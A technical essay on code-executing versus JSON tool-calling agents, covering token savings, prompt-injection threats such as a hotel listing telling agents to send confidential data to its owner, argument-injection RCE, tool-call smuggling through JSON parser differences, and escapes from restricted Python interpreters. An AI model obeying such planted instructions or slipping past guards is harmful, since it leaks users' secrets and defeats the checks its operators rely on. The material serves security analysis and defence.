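Cloudflare published a similar idea more than five weeks before Anthropic. *Code Mode* (Varda and Pai, September 2025) describes software that turns an MCP server's schemas into TypeScript declarations. The model sees these declarations and a single tool that runs code. The code runs in a sandbox without internet access. Each tool call it makes goes back to the agent's software, which holds the passwords and forwards the call to the right server. Only what the script prints returns to the model.

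Like Wang and colleagues, Varda and Pai argue that models do better in code because they have seen so much of it in training. They publish no measurements. The first version also loaded all the tool declarations into the context, so it saved tokens on tool results but few on the tool catalogue.

Cloudflare's second version removed the declarations as well. Carey's later post, also titled *Code Mode*, introduces an MCP server for Cloudflare's entire API, which has more than 2,500 operations. The server offers two tools, `search` and `execute`, which each take a piece of JavaScript as their only argument. Code sent to `search` looks through a machine-readable description of the API, and code sent to `execute` calls the operations.

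Carey's example is a user who wants to protect a website against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic. After reading some documentation, the agent takes four steps:

1. It searches the interface for operations related to firewalls and rule sets, and gets back ten.
2. It looks up the categories of rules that one of these operations supports.
3. It runs a script that lists the rules the website already has.
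4. It runs another script that fetches the settings for two of them.

The model reads a few short lists and none of the remaining 2,500 operations. The example ends before the agent changes any settings, so it doesn't show whether the agent could finish the job. The agent also uses two of its four calls to find out what the interface offers, which it wouldn't need to do if the relevant definitions were already loaded.

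Carey reports that the two tools, `search` and `execute`, take up about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.17 million for a server that defines every operation as a separate tool, a reduction of 99.9%. He used a standard tokenizer to count the tokens in the tool definitions, so the figures leave out the code the model writes and the results the tools return. He doesn't report how often agents complete tasks.

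The comparison also depends on how a developer would otherwise write the definitions. With minimal schemas, they take about 244,000 tokens, roughly a fifth of Carey's 1.17 million, according to Cloudflare's description of the server, reproduced in Glama's *Cloudflare MCP Server*. Few developers would load either version, since the larger one is more than most models can read at once. An agent that uses tool search would be a fairer comparison, but Cloudflare gives no total for one.

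Carey objects to tool search because someone has to maintain the search function and every matching tool uses tokens. He also considers giving the agent a command line, where it can read each program's instructions as needed, but points out that a shell gives an attacker more to exploit.

As of late 2026, Cloudflare offers both versions to developers building their own servers. Its *Build a Code Mode MCP server* recommends the single code tool, with all its declarations loaded, for a manageable number of tools, and the `search` and `execute` pair for large interfaces. Cloudflare cuts off results at about 6,000 tokens, so a script that returns all 30 hotel listings would lose more than half of them. Neither version includes a lasting approval step for each call within a script, so developers who want a person to confirm every email have to build that check into the email tool or the code that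 forwards requests.

### What a company gives up

*DADL* (Dunkel, 2026) applies the same pattern to the many services that a company uses internally. It proposes a format in which a text file describes each service's login method and operations, including how sensitive each operation is. One shared program reads all the files and gives the model `search` and `execute`, so adding a service doesn't require a new server.

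Dunkel's public collection has 1,833 tools for 20 services. He estimates that their definitions would take about 142,000 tokens as ordinary MCP tools, against about 1,000 for the two tools. For a typical single service with about 92 tools, the two tools would reduce definition tokens 5.9-fold. Like Cloudflare's figure, these estimates exclude the tokens used by each search and script. Dunkel didn't compare how well agents perform with the two designs.

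He is more open about the disadvantages than either of the larger companies. With ordinary MCP, software between the model and the tools can read, approve or log each call. With Code Mode, that software receives only a call to `execute` with a block of JavaScript inside. Some applications let users set permissions for each tool or ask them to approve each use, and these features no longer work because Code Mode exposes only two tools to the application. Developers have to adapt their logs to record the calls inside a script. Exposing some tools separately would restore these features, but their definitions would again take up space in the model's context.

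Dunkel also notes that an injected instruction can now lead the model to write code that combines calls in unexpected ways. In his system, the shared program still checks each call inside a script against the user's permissions and records the result, so a company can keep a complete log if it relies on that program instead of the agent's interface. The permissions use labels such as "read", "write" and "dangerous", which are assigned by whoever writes each file. If a tool is labeled incorrectly, the check may allow something it shouldn't.

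These losses depend on which system receives the calls. With Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, the developer's application still receives each call and can ask the user to approve an email before sending it. This control requires one exchange with the application for each batch of calls.

### Tokens and accuracy on the same tasks

*HyperTool* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares tokens and task success in the same experiment, a comparison missing from the largest vendor figures. Its agent has one tool, which runs a block of code that can call existing MCP tools. The definitions of those tools stay in the model's instructions, so any token savings come from the tools' results.

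The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3, an open model, on 10,422 examples of agents working this way. For comparison, they trained the same models on step-by-step tool calls, using the same tasks and the same larger model to generate examples. They then tested the agents on four areas of MCP-Universe, a benchmark with real MCP servers. These are the results for the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, overall and in two of those areas:

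| Area | Accuracy, step by step | Accuracy, code blocks | Tokens, step by step | Tokens, code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 32.5% | 62.5% | 916,000 | 199,000 |
| Web search | 16.0% | 18.0% | 861,000 | 1,379,000 |
| All four areas | 20.9% | 33.3% | 955,000 | 816,000 |

Writing code nearly doubled the agents' accuracy in financial analysis and cut token use by 78%. Those tasks often involve fetching figures, filtering them and calculating a total. In web search, the agents used 60% more tokens for a gain of two points. Du and colleagues attribute the extra tokens to deeper exploration, but a two-point gain is weak evidence that the exploration helped. Across all the tasks, writing code cut token use by 15%.

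The researchers ended any run that reached 50 tool calls or 128,000 tokens of context. They say the step-by-step agents often ran out of context on long tasks, so part of the accuracy gain comes from fitting more work within the limit. A model with a larger context might gain less. The agents were also small and not very accurate, and stronger models may behave differently. Anthropic, for example, reports better results and lower token use with code in web research, where Du and colleagues found higher token use.

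Du and colleagues also gave the smaller model both ordinary tool calls and code blocks. Its accuracy was 26.9%, compared with 33.3% when it had to make every call in a code block. They suggest that a small model has trouble choosing between the two. With code blocks only, 44% of its blocks still contained just one call.

### How much of a programming language the savings need

Most of these savings don't require general Python. Loading fewer definitions requires a way to search for tools, which Anthropic's search feature provides without the model writing any code. Cloudflare's `search` tool uses code, but the code in Carey's example only loops over a list and checks for certain words.

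Keeping results out of the context takes a little more, because the script has to call declared tools, hold their results in variables, and filter, sort or add them up. The hotel script does this with a loop and Python's `min` function. Anthropic's employee expense example also runs calls in parallel and converts the result to JSON, but a platform could provide both operations as fixed functions. HyperTool's more complicated blocks average more than 40 lines but consist mostly of the same operations.

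Cloudflare runs scripts in a sandbox that has no file system and blocks direct internet access by default. Dunkel's sandbox forbids scripts from loading modules, reading files or running text as code. Both companies' token counts apply with these restrictions in place, but neither company has tested whether agents would complete more tasks without them.

Some of the other benefits need more access. In Anthropic's first design, the agent browses files to find its tools, although Anthropic suggests a search tool as an alternative. Agents need file storage to save partial results, resume a task later or keep a useful function for next time. An agent that trains a statistical model, as in the CodeAct paper, needs software packages. Anthropic doesn't give separate token figures for any of these uses.

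Programmatic tool calling runs in a container with a general Python environment, so Anthropic's measurements don't show how much its scripts relied on features beyond tool calls and simple data processing. Running the same tasks with a minimal language and with full Python could show this, but none of these companies has published such a test.

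## What can an attacker do in each design?

General Python is useful to an attacker as well as to the agent. Suppose the owner of hotel H07 adds an instruction to the listing's description for AI agents to send any confidential information they have to an address he controls. The harm depends on whether the model reads and obeys the instruction and on what its next action can reach, and the two designs differ in both respects.

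### One instruction, two agents

The JSON agent always reads the sentence, because each listing comes back to the model in full. If the model obeys, its next action still has to be a call to one of three tools. Looking up another hotel or converting a price doesn't help the owner, but sending an email does. The schema for `send_email` accepts any text as the recipient, so the model can write to the owner and include anything in its context, such as the user's request, the developer's instructions or the other 29 listings. It can't include the password for the email service, because the password stays in the host process and none of the three tools returns it.

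The code agent may never read the instruction in H07's description, because the script from the first section sends the model only the name and price of the cheapest hotel. The owner could instead put the instruction in the hotel's name and advertise a very low price, so that the script prints it. The model would also read the description if it printed a sample listing to learn the field names, or if it checked the five cheapest hotels before choosing one.

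Once the model obeys the attacker's sentence, the code agent can do much more damage than the JSON agent, because its next action can be any Python program. If that program runs in the host process without restrictions, it can collect the email password and any files the process can read, and send them directly to the attacker over the network. Limiting `send_email` to the user's own address would stop the JSON agent from leaking anything, but not the code agent, which doesn't need that tool.

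Attackers can also run code in the interpreter without manipulating the model. Suppose a script converts a price from text to a number by evaluating the text as a Python expression. Whatever the owner typed in the price field then runs as code, even if it never entered the model's context. Felendler and colleagues include this among 16 classes of threat to agents that call MCP tools from code, along with scripts that paste a tool's result into a shell command or a database query.

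### What each agent can reach

The table compares the JSON agent and its three tools with a code agent that runs ordinary Python in the host process. The last column lists the component that must prevent misuse by the code agent.

| Target | JSON agent | Code agent, no restrictions | What has to stop misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared tools | All three, with any arguments the schemas allow | The same tools, in any combination and any number of times | Checks on each call, in the tool or in the software that forwards the call |
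| Language runtime | Nothing | Running text as code, and Python's internal objects | A restricted interpreter |
| Installed libraries | Only what the tools use internally | Every package on the machine | An import allowlist, or a sandbox that contains few packages |
| Files | Nothing | Every file the host process can read or change | The sandbox's file system and the operating system's permissions |
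| Secrets | Nothing, unless a tool returns them | Passwords and keys in the process's memory and environment | The developer, who has to keep secrets out of the place where the code runs |
| Network | The hotel, currency and email services | Any address the machine can reach, including private ones | The sandbox's network rules |
| Computing time | As many turns as the agent software allows | A loop that never ends | Limits on time, memory and tool calls that the script can't change |
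| State between steps | The conversation | The conversation, plus variables, functions and files from earlier scripts | The runtime, which can start each script afresh |

The JSON column depends on which tools the developer declares. A tool that reads files would change one row, and a shell tool would change nearly all of them. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes tighter permissions for coding agents, divides the effects of the agents' tools into reading files, writing files and running commands. Running commands is the broadest category because an unrestricted command can use the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's version history or install packages with the user's privileges.

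Even a loop that ends can help an attacker. A two-line script can send 1,000 spam emails, while a JSON agent has to write out 1,000 calls and may reach a limit on turns or output first. Dunkel's system for company tools, described in the previous section, stops a script after 30 seconds by default and caps the number of tool calls it can make.

An attack in one step can affect later steps if the interpreter keeps its state. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a framework for testing agents that work with images, can run a model's code in an interpreter that stays open between steps, so later scripts can reuse earlier data. If the hotel agent worked this way without other protection, an injected instruction could lead it to replace `send_email` with an altered version, which a later, otherwise harmless script would then call.

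*MM-ToolSandBox* protects its interpreter in three layers. It checks the code before running it and rejects forbidden imports and unsafe operations. While the code runs, it restricts access to files, intercepts dangerous system calls and caps memory. It also limits running time and the length of the output. Its structured-call mode depends on the same protection, because one of the tools in that mode runs code in the same interpreter.

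### Permitted calls can still do harm

Many attacks need only the agent's declared tools. *MCPTox* (2025) tests agents against tools whose descriptions contain hidden instructions. When an attack succeeds, the agent misuses a trusted tool, and filters that search for harmful content miss the call because it looks like normal use. More capable models were often easier to attack. For example, turning on reasoning for the Qwen3 models raised the average attack success rate by 27.8%.

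The hotel's developer can limit the damage by having the software fill in the user's address, so that the model writes only the subject and body. The owner can then no longer direct the email to himself, but he may still be able to get the model to send the user a false price or a link to a fake payment page. The schema allows both because they are valid text for the body of an email.

Even without an instruction, the owner could advertise a room at one euro and add fees on arrival, and both agents would probably recommend it.

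### Tools that turn arguments back into code

A structured call can also lead to code execution if the tool passes its arguments to a shell, a database or an interpreter. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes this problem in three popular agents, which it doesn't name. (RCE, or remote code execution, means that an outsider can run programs on someone else's machine.) The agents could run some commands without asking the user, such as commands to search files or show a project's history. In each agent, a single prompt was enough to run code of the attacker's choice without the user's approval.

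The cause was similar in all three. The agents checked which program the model was trying to run but didn't fully check the options passed to it. Many ordinary command-line programs have options that start another program or write a file, so permission to run a search tool can amount to permission to run anything. One agent hardly restricted the options. Another blocked the options its developers knew to be dangerous but missed other dangerous ones.

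The last had a dedicated search tool, which is closer to a structured call. The model supplied only a search term, and the tool inserted it into a command. If the term looked like a command-line option, the search program treated it as one. A hotel agent could have the same flaw if its `search_hotels` tool passed the model's text to a command-line program. The schema would not prevent the attack if it only required a string, because the attacker's text is a string.

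Many command-line programs accept a separator that marks everything after it as data. Trail of Bits recommends that tools always put one before the model's text and start programs directly instead of through a shell. It considers dedicated tools with these protections much safer than a list of approved commands, but still recommends a sandbox as the main defence because no one can reliably filter hundreds of options across many programs.

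Microsoft (2026) reported a similar flaw in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. The agent chose a declared tool and passed parameters to it as designed, but the framework used those parameters in code. A single prompt could start a program on the machine that ran the agent. The flaw, CVE-2026-26030, affected agents that used the framework's default in-memory store for searchable data. According to PointGuard AI's *Semantic Kernel Lets a Prompt Open a Shell (CVE-2026-25592, CVE-2026-26030)*, the fixes for this and a second critical flaw came out in versions 1.39.4 for Python and 1.71.0 for .NET.

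A tool that only reads web pages can also let an attacker run code if the agent's machine runs services that trust local connections. Microsoft (2026) described such a flaw in AutoGen Studio, another of its tools for building agents. A web page that the agent visited could reach a privileged service on the same computer and run code there. Microsoft found the flaw during development, and the affected component was never released on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages.

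### When two programs read the same call differently

Developers can check a structured call before it runs, but the check only helps if the same call then runs. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) shows that this may not happen. An agent's software often includes a guard, which approves or denies each call and logs the decision, and an executor, which runs the tool. These are usually separate programs, often in different languages, and each separately converts the JSON text into data.

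The JSON standard leaves parts of that conversion undefined. For example, it recommends unique field names but doesn't specify how to handle duplicates. JavaScript keeps the last value, while other software keeps the first or rejects the call. Some programs also ignore capitalization in field names. If the guard and the executor handle these cases differently, the guard can approve one call while the executor runs another. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz call this tool-call smuggling. In the hotel example, the guard could check an email addressed to the user while the executor sends it to the owner, and the log would show only the approved version.

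Researchers gave identical text to 17 configurations of software that agents use. Twelve were parsers, which turn JSON text into data, and five were validators, which check data against a schema. The parsers included Python's and Go's standard ones, the one in the LangChain agent framework, and two from official MCP software development kits. Ordinary calls caused no disagreements. When calls contained repeated or disguised field names, 43 of the 55 pairs of parsers in real use disagreed at least once about the value of an important field. For 21 of 22 calls with unusual types or numbers, one MCP kit accepted the call and the other rejected it.

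The researchers then built three complete attacks:

- A guard approved the cancellation of the user's own flight reservation, and the executor cancelled another customer's.
- A field that the guard didn't examine ended up in a shell command.
- A guard that blocked a file by name allowed the same name in an encoded spelling.

The log recorded only the approved call each time. These attackers rewrite the call after the model has produced it, for instance through a compromised gateway between the model's provider and the agent. A hotel owner can't do that because he can only write text that the model reads.

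To see what such an attacker could do, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested ten models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also tested three of the models against an attacker who runs a tool server and can therefore write a tool's schema as well:

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker tries to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text the agent reads | Get a repeated or disguised field name into a call | 0 of 250 trials |
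| Text the agent reads | Create a file whose name the guard blocks | 0 of 100 calls |
| Text the agent reads | Hide a disguised field in a text argument that itself contains JSON | Guard and executor disagreed on 82 of 84 calls |
| Text and a tool's schema | Obtain the name of the user's computer through an extra field | 29 of 30 trials |
| Text and a tool's schema | Obtain the user's email address through an extra field in ten other tools | 133 of 150 trials |

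The first result is less certain for seven of the models because their interfaces return calls that software has already parsed, which would hide a repeated name. The third result comes from replaying the models' output through a Python guard and a Go executor, not from a live attack. It applies only to tools that accept JSON inside a text argument, and the researchers found 24 of those among 5,778 tools on public MCP servers. The owner of H07 probably can't use tool-call smuggling unless a hotel tool works that way.

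The attacks in the last two rows require a malicious tool server. The server copies a legitimate tool, adds one field to its schema, and explains in a note to the agent what to put in that field. The model fills it in, but the guard still has the original schema, which doesn't forbid extra fields. In the 30 trials targeting the computer's name, the user had told the model to follow the note's requirements exactly. With neutral requests, the name still leaked in 23 of 30 trials.

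The researchers also tested five defences against an attacker who knows which one is in use. Strict schema checking failed because the altered calls were valid. Some providers can force a model's output to match a schema, but that doesn't prevent a gateway from changing the call later. Parsing the call twice and rejecting it if the results differed caught some attacks and missed others, depending on the parsers. When the guard parsed the call once but forwarded the original text, the executor parsed it again and the attacks still worked.

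The remaining defence stopped every attack tested. The software parses each call once, including any JSON inside its text arguments, and keeps only the fields in the approved schema. The guard checks the resulting data, and the executor runs exactly what the guard checked. If the call has to cross a network, the guard adds a cryptographic seal covering the call and its identifier. Of 7,412 crafted calls in one test, 361 ran the attacker's action with no defence, 352 with strict checking and none with this defence. This defence also blocked none of 1,120 harmless calls.

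Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz wrote the guards' rules themselves, so the results don't show how often real deployments are vulnerable. Their defence doesn't check types or handle schemas that offer several alternative formats. A simpler fix for the attack with the extra field is to have the approved schema reject fields it doesn't list.

Programmatic tool calling doesn't avoid this problem, because the calls inside a script also reach the application as structured requests.

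### The same attacks on both designs

Two studies compare attacks on JSON and code agents on the same tasks. Both are small, and no larger comparison appears to have come out by November 2026.

Felendler and colleagues built a database server with tools for looking up users, managing sessions and granting access to doors. They tested four attacks with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, changing only the part of the server that the attacker was supposed to control:

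| What the attacker does | What the agent does | Designs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hides an instruction in a file's description | Searches for the opposite of what the user asked for | JSON and code |
| Writes a tool description that requires a step that breaks the connection | Keeps retrying without finishing | JSON and code |
| Has a tool return another person's passkey | Reports the wrong person's access rights | Code only |
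| Hides an instruction in an error message | Creates an administrator account with access to every door | Code only |

The study reports whether each attack worked but not how often. Felendler and colleagues write that success rates were consistent across the two models but don't publish the rates.

The results for the last two attacks are puzzling. If a tool returns the wrong passkey, a JSON agent would presumably copy it into the next call and get the same wrong answer. The paper doesn't explain why this attack would work only on code. It attributes the error-message result to JSON agents treating errors as feedback and not rewriting a program in response. But a JSON agent also reads error messages, and it could follow instructions in one by calling the same tools that the script called. With current models, this attack might succeed or fail against either design.

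None of the four attacks uses anything beyond the declared tools, so they don't show what an attacker gains from access to files, secrets or the network. That access is the main difference in the earlier table. Felendler and colleagues analyzed the risks of reading forbidden files, exhausting resources and escaping isolation, but didn't test them.

The other comparison is a small pilot in Rai's study of a simulated company. He hid attacks in tool results and ran six tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, for 108 runs per design. A program checked the company's state afterwards to see whether the attacker had achieved the goal. The attacks succeeded in 14.8% of runs with JSON (about 16 runs) and 9.3% with code (about 10).

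Rai points out that the difference could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 3 points in favor of JSON to 14 points in favor of code, and the true uncertainty is larger because the runs repeat only six tasks. Code agents may be somewhat harder to attack because they read less of the tools' output, but this experiment is too small to show it. Rai also wrote all the attacks himself, and only one style worked.

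None of the attacks succeeded against Rai's other code agent, which can use only the two or three tools that a smaller model picks for each task. These usually didn't include the tools the attacker needed. Rai doesn't give a figure for a JSON agent with the same restriction, which might have resisted the attacks equally well.

The short list helps only if the attacker can't influence which tools are on it. Rai added a malicious tool with an instruction in its description to always select it. A general-purpose model put the tool on the list in all 39 tasks, and a model he had trained to choose tools for the list did so in 62% of them.

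Rai measured success by the state of the simulated company, so his test probably wouldn't have counted a script that read files on the test machine. A study measuring the full difference between the designs would need to run the same injected instructions against both and also record what happens outside the tools, such as which files the agent opened and where it sent data.

### Reach and success rates

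The number of things an attacker can reach doesn't determine how often attacks succeed. Suppose the model obeys the hotel owner's instruction in 5 of 100 searches in either design, a 5% attack success rate. If the JSON agent can email only the user, each success produces a misleading email. Each success against an unrestricted code agent could expose every password in the host process.

Published attack success rates vary widely even when the agent's tools stay the same. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks to fit the target, grouped its banking tasks by how much the user left for the agent to decide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, the attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when users left the most open, 23.2% in the middle group and 13.9% when users specified everything. A request to follow a hotel's booking instructions leaves much more open than a request to email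 the cheapest of 30 hotels.

The attacker's skill also matters. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) tested several attacks on coding agents that could run commands. For most combinations of older agents and models, the strongest attack made the agent run the attacker's command in 80% to 100% of attempts. Attacks from three existing benchmarks rarely worked in the same tests. A low attack success rate on a standard benchmark may therefore mean only that its attacks are weak.

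*ToolHazard* (2026) reports that attacks succeed substantially more often when tools return free text than when they return JSON or another structured format, possibly because structure makes it clearer where data begins and ends. This finding concerns the results the model reads, not the form of its actions, but it could still apply to code agents because their scripts often print plain text.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that attacks on tool-using agents succeeded in 4.82% of chats in a large public competition. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time, though real attempts are rarely independent.

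*V³AST-Bench* (2026) tests agents that run code, pairing each of 212 risky tasks with an ordinary version to check that the agent can do the work. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code completed 92.0% of the ordinary tasks but caused verified harm in 20.9% of the risky tasks it was eligible for. The 20.9% isn't comparable with the 4.82% from the competition, because the tasks, models and definitions of success all differ. The benchmark also doesn't test agents limited to JSON calls, so it doesn't show how much of the harm depends on running code.

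One kind of attack does depend on the design. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) compares attacks written as plain-language instructions with attacks hidden in files that an agent runs. Stronger models and more cautious agent software sometimes resisted the written instructions, but the hidden code worked more consistently because the agent often ran it without reading it. A hotel agent with three JSON tools can't run such a file, but a code agent that downloads a package to convert currencies could.

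## How does a restricted Python interpreter work?

Hugging Face's smolagents includes a restricted Python interpreter, `LocalPythonExecutor`, that is itself written in Python. It can run the hotel script and stops many mistakes, but Hugging Face now tells developers not to rely on it to stop an attacker.

### From text to a tree

Ordinary Python translates a script into low-level instructions and runs them. The `LocalPythonExecutor` in smolagents parses the script into an abstract syntax tree, a data structure that shows how the parts of each line fit together. It then executes the tree operation by operation, according to Hugging Face's guide. Smolagents has its own function for each kind of node in the tree, such as assignments, loops and function calls. If a script contains an operation that smolagents doesn't define, execution stops with an error.

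One line of the hotel script picks the cheapest offer, `euros, name = min(offers)`. In simplified form, its tree looks like this:

```
Assign
├── targets: Tuple
│   ├── Name: euros
│   └── Name: name
└── value: Call
    ├── function: Name: min
    └── argument: Name: offers
```

The interpreter works through it as follows:

1. The function for assignments needs a value to assign, so it passes the `Call` node to the function for calls.
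2. The function for calls finds `min` in a table that holds the permitted built-in functions and the agent's tools.
3. The interpreter looks up `offers` among the script's variables, which it keeps in a dictionary of its own, and gets the list of 30 offers.
4. It calls Python's real `min` function on the list and gets back a price and a hotel name.
5. It checks that the result isn't a forbidden module or function.
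6. It stores the price and the name in its dictionary as `euros` and `name`.

In the fourth step the interpreter runs `min` as ordinary Python and doesn't check what happens inside it. It treats the agent's tools the same way. `get_hotel_price` can use the network even though the script that calls it can't, because the developer wrote the tool and it runs with the full permissions of the host process. The restrictions apply to the steps the model writes and to the results that real functions return.

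### What the interpreter refuses

Suppose the model writes a script to save its results and starts it with `import os`, which loads Python's module for working with files and other programs. The line is valid Python, so the parser accepts it. When the interpreter reaches the import, it compares `os` with the import allowlist, doesn't find it, and raises an error that gives the line and the permitted modules. The model receives the error and can write the script another way.

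The interpreter only discovers the problem when it reaches the line. If the script had already sent an email, the email would stay sent.

By default, the allowlist contains 11 modules from Python's standard library: `collections`, `datetime`, `itertools`, `math`, `queue`, `random`, `re`, `stat`, `statistics`, `time` and `unicodedata`. They cover dates, calculations, text patterns and ways of organizing data. None is meant for opening files or network connections, though `stat` interprets codes that describe files. The developer can add other modules, such as `numpy` for numerical work.

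A permitted module may hold a reference to a forbidden one, so an allowlist of names isn't enough. Python's `random` module uses `os` internally, so a script that loads `random` could reach `os` without importing it directly. In early 2025, Hugging Face handled this by blocking submodules that matched a list of dangerous patterns. It later added a check on the result of every operation, announced in *New smolagents update*, which raises an error if the result is a module such as `os` or a function that runs commands or executes text as code. Checking the value is more reliable than checking its name, because a script can store the same function under any name.

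The interpreter also blocks access to special attributes, the double-underscore names through which Python exposes its internal objects. For example, `__class__` returns an object's class. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, an attacker could use prompt injection to bypass this check.

### Limits on work, time and output

The interpreter counts operations so that it can stop a script that would otherwise run forever. According to the notes in *python executor*, a program built on smolagents' interpreter, the limits are 10 million operations and 1 million repetitions of a `while` loop. The hotel script needs about a thousand operations.

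Counting operations doesn't limit time, because a single operation may call a function that runs for an hour. The version described in *python executor* had no time limit. By version 1.25.0, from May 2026, the interpreter had a default limit of 30 seconds, which the developer can change or switch off, as Hugging Face's *Python code executors* explains. Even without a bug, the hotel script would exceed this limit if each of its 61 tool calls took half a second, for a total of 30.5 seconds.

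Printed output has a default limit of 50,000 characters. The script's one line is far below that, but printing all 30 listings at about 2,000 characters each would exceed it. The interpreter keeps its variables between scripts, so the model could still print the rest in its next turn.

### Why Python is hard to restrict from inside

Python lets a program examine almost everything about itself while it runs, a feature called introspection. Programmers use it for debugging and writing flexible libraries. It also lets a script use any object it receives to reach others.

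The variable `hotel` in the script holds a dictionary. A program can get the dictionary's class, and from that the class it derives from. All Python classes ultimately derive from one called `object`, and Python can list the classes that derive from any given class. A program can therefore start with `hotel` and reach classes that the rest of the agent software has loaded, some of which may open files or start programs. A function written in Python also holds a reference to the variables of the module that defines it, so a program may be able to get the tool's password through `get_hotel_price`.

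Years before code agents existed, the Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python* described how a script can get around restrictions. In an example from Michael Chermside, a developer gives a script a single open file and means to share nothing else, but the script can ask for the file's class and use that class to open any other file. Chermside argued that closing such gaps one at a time is a poor approach to security because there are usually more that nobody has considered.

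A gap is serious because a script that gets through it has all the permissions of the host process. The operating system handles a request to open the file with the email password the same way whether it came from the developer's code or from a line that a hotel owner got the model to write.

A sandbox built inside Python also has to trust a large amount of C code. Stinner (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, counted more than 126,000 lines in the main directories of Python 3.4. Removing functions from the script's view reduces this less than one might expect. Stinner pointed out in a 2016 discussion that the text string type alone has about 20,000 lines of C behind it, a figure D'Aprano (2016) repeats in his reply, *Challenge*.

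Stinner was writing about a sandbox that passed scripts to Python's own interpreter. Smolagents has an advantage over that design because its interpreter runs only the language features its developers chose to support. But the script's strings, lists and functions are still real Python objects with the same connections to everything else, so the interpreter has to recognize and block each route through them.

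### Forbidden lists and missing functions

A developer can restrict code by listing what it may do or what it may not. If an import allowlist omits a harmless module such as `datetime`, scripts that import it fail until someone adds it. But an attacker can use any dangerous function missing from a forbidden list, and the developer may never find out.

Smolagents allows only listed imports and supported operations, and it also checks results and special attributes for things that are forbidden. *Python jails* (Stinner, 2011) describes a similar mixture in Stinner's own sandbox, pysandbox, which had a list of permitted built-in functions and a list of forbidden object attributes. A year later, *Add a frozendict builtin type* (Stinner, 2012) described pysandbox as relying mostly on a list of what was forbidden, where any omission would be a vulnerability.

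A safer approach is to run the script in an environment that doesn't contain the dangerous function. If the environment has no function for opening files, no sequence of steps can lead to one. PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, offers a sandbox close to this. By default, it sends every request for system access to a separate program, which decides whether to carry it out (Coghlan, 2014, *Reviving restricted mode?*). Stinner objected that somebody still has to write the rules for that program, and that this is very hard. That is a real drawback, but a forgotten permission there makes a script fail instead of letting an attacker through.

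An interpreter like smolagents' can't remove the dangerous functions from its process, because the agent software needs them to open files, connect to the model's provider and send the user's email. A small interpreter could avoid this problem by giving scripts its own kinds of numbers, lists and functions in place of real Python objects, so that scripts couldn't use them to reach the dangerous functions. Mistakes in the interpreter could still let an attacker escape, and scripts couldn't use ordinary Python packages.

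### Earlier attempts

Python's developers faced the same problem in the 1990s. Grail, a web browser written in Python, could download small Python programs from any website and run them on the user's computer. The Python documentation uses Grail to explain why Python needed a way to run untrusted code, which the standard library provided through two modules. `rexec` let code use only modules and functions thought to be safe. It could prevent scripts from using files and network connections, but not from using up memory or processor time. `Bastion`, used alongside it, controlled which attributes of an object a script could read. By default it hid functions whose names began with an underscore, much as smolagents refuses special attributes.

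In *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py*, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum (2003), announced the end of both modules. He wrote that they had serious security problems the developers didn't have the resources to fix, and that anyone using them to protect against anonymous code should stop immediately. Older versions had holes too, but those that came with Python 2.2 were "big enough to drive an airplane carrier through". According to the Python Wiki, new-style classes, a redesign of Python's class system, were partly to blame. The developers disabled both modules in Python 2.3 and removed them in Python 3.0. The documentation stayed online for people reading old code, with a warning about known vulnerabilities.

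Victor Stinner, one of Python's core developers, tried again with pysandbox, which he released in June 2010 and hoped to include in Python itself once it was safe and stable. It built on an experiment by a developer called Tav, who had challenged Python's developers to break his sandbox, which they quickly did.

The first vulnerability came three months after the release, and each fix was followed by another problem. Stinner also removed the time limit because it didn't work on long calculations in functions written in C. In late 2013, participants in a security challenge found two new vulnerabilities in less than a day. In one of them, a function unrelated to reading files could reveal their contents. Stinner concluded from this that blocking the obvious functions would never be enough, and declared the project "broken by design".

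He also complained that pysandbox had become nearly useless for legitimate code. It blocked basic operations such as deleting a dictionary entry, and developers couldn't pass it ordinary objects. He wrote that it couldn't be used in practice for anything more complex than evaluating "1+(2*3)". The hotel script would have been well beyond it. The GitHub page for vstinner's *pysandbox* now includes the advice "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite", and the project has been read-only since August 2019.

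RestrictedPython has lasted much longer. It comes from Zope, a system for building websites, and is used on sites that let their users add features by writing scripts. It replaces Python's compile step with its own, which rejects forbidden language features before any of the script runs. If the script passes, Python's normal interpreter runs it with a reduced set of built-in functions. Developers who use it can also supply guard functions that control imports and access to attributes. RestrictedPython's developers warn that the compile step isn't a sufficient sandbox, since a script could still call libraries unless access to those is restricted too.

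The RestrictedPython project released version 8.2 on May 29, 2026, and supports Python 3.10 to 3.14. It may have survived partly because its developers promise less than pysandbox did. They state that it "is not a sandbox system or a secured environment" and recommend other security measures for the server around it.

### How Hugging Face changed its description

Hugging Face took about a year and a half to reach a similar position. The table gives its wording in successive documents, with release dates from PyPI and the release pages.

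| Document | Date | Description of the local interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Early safety guide | Undated, before March 2025 | Used "without ever observing any damage", but "not watertight" |
| Safety guide during version 1.9.2 | Between February 15 and March 5, 2025 | No damage observed, but "certainly not watertight" |
| Safety guide for 1.13.0 | April 2, 2025 | The same, with a warning that no solution is completely safe |
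| Class reference for 1.25.0 | May 14, 2026 | "suitable for running untrusted code" |
| README for 1.25.0 | May 14, 2026 | "not a security sandbox" and "can be bypassed" |
| Class reference and README for 1.26.0 | Later in 2026 | "not a security sandbox" |

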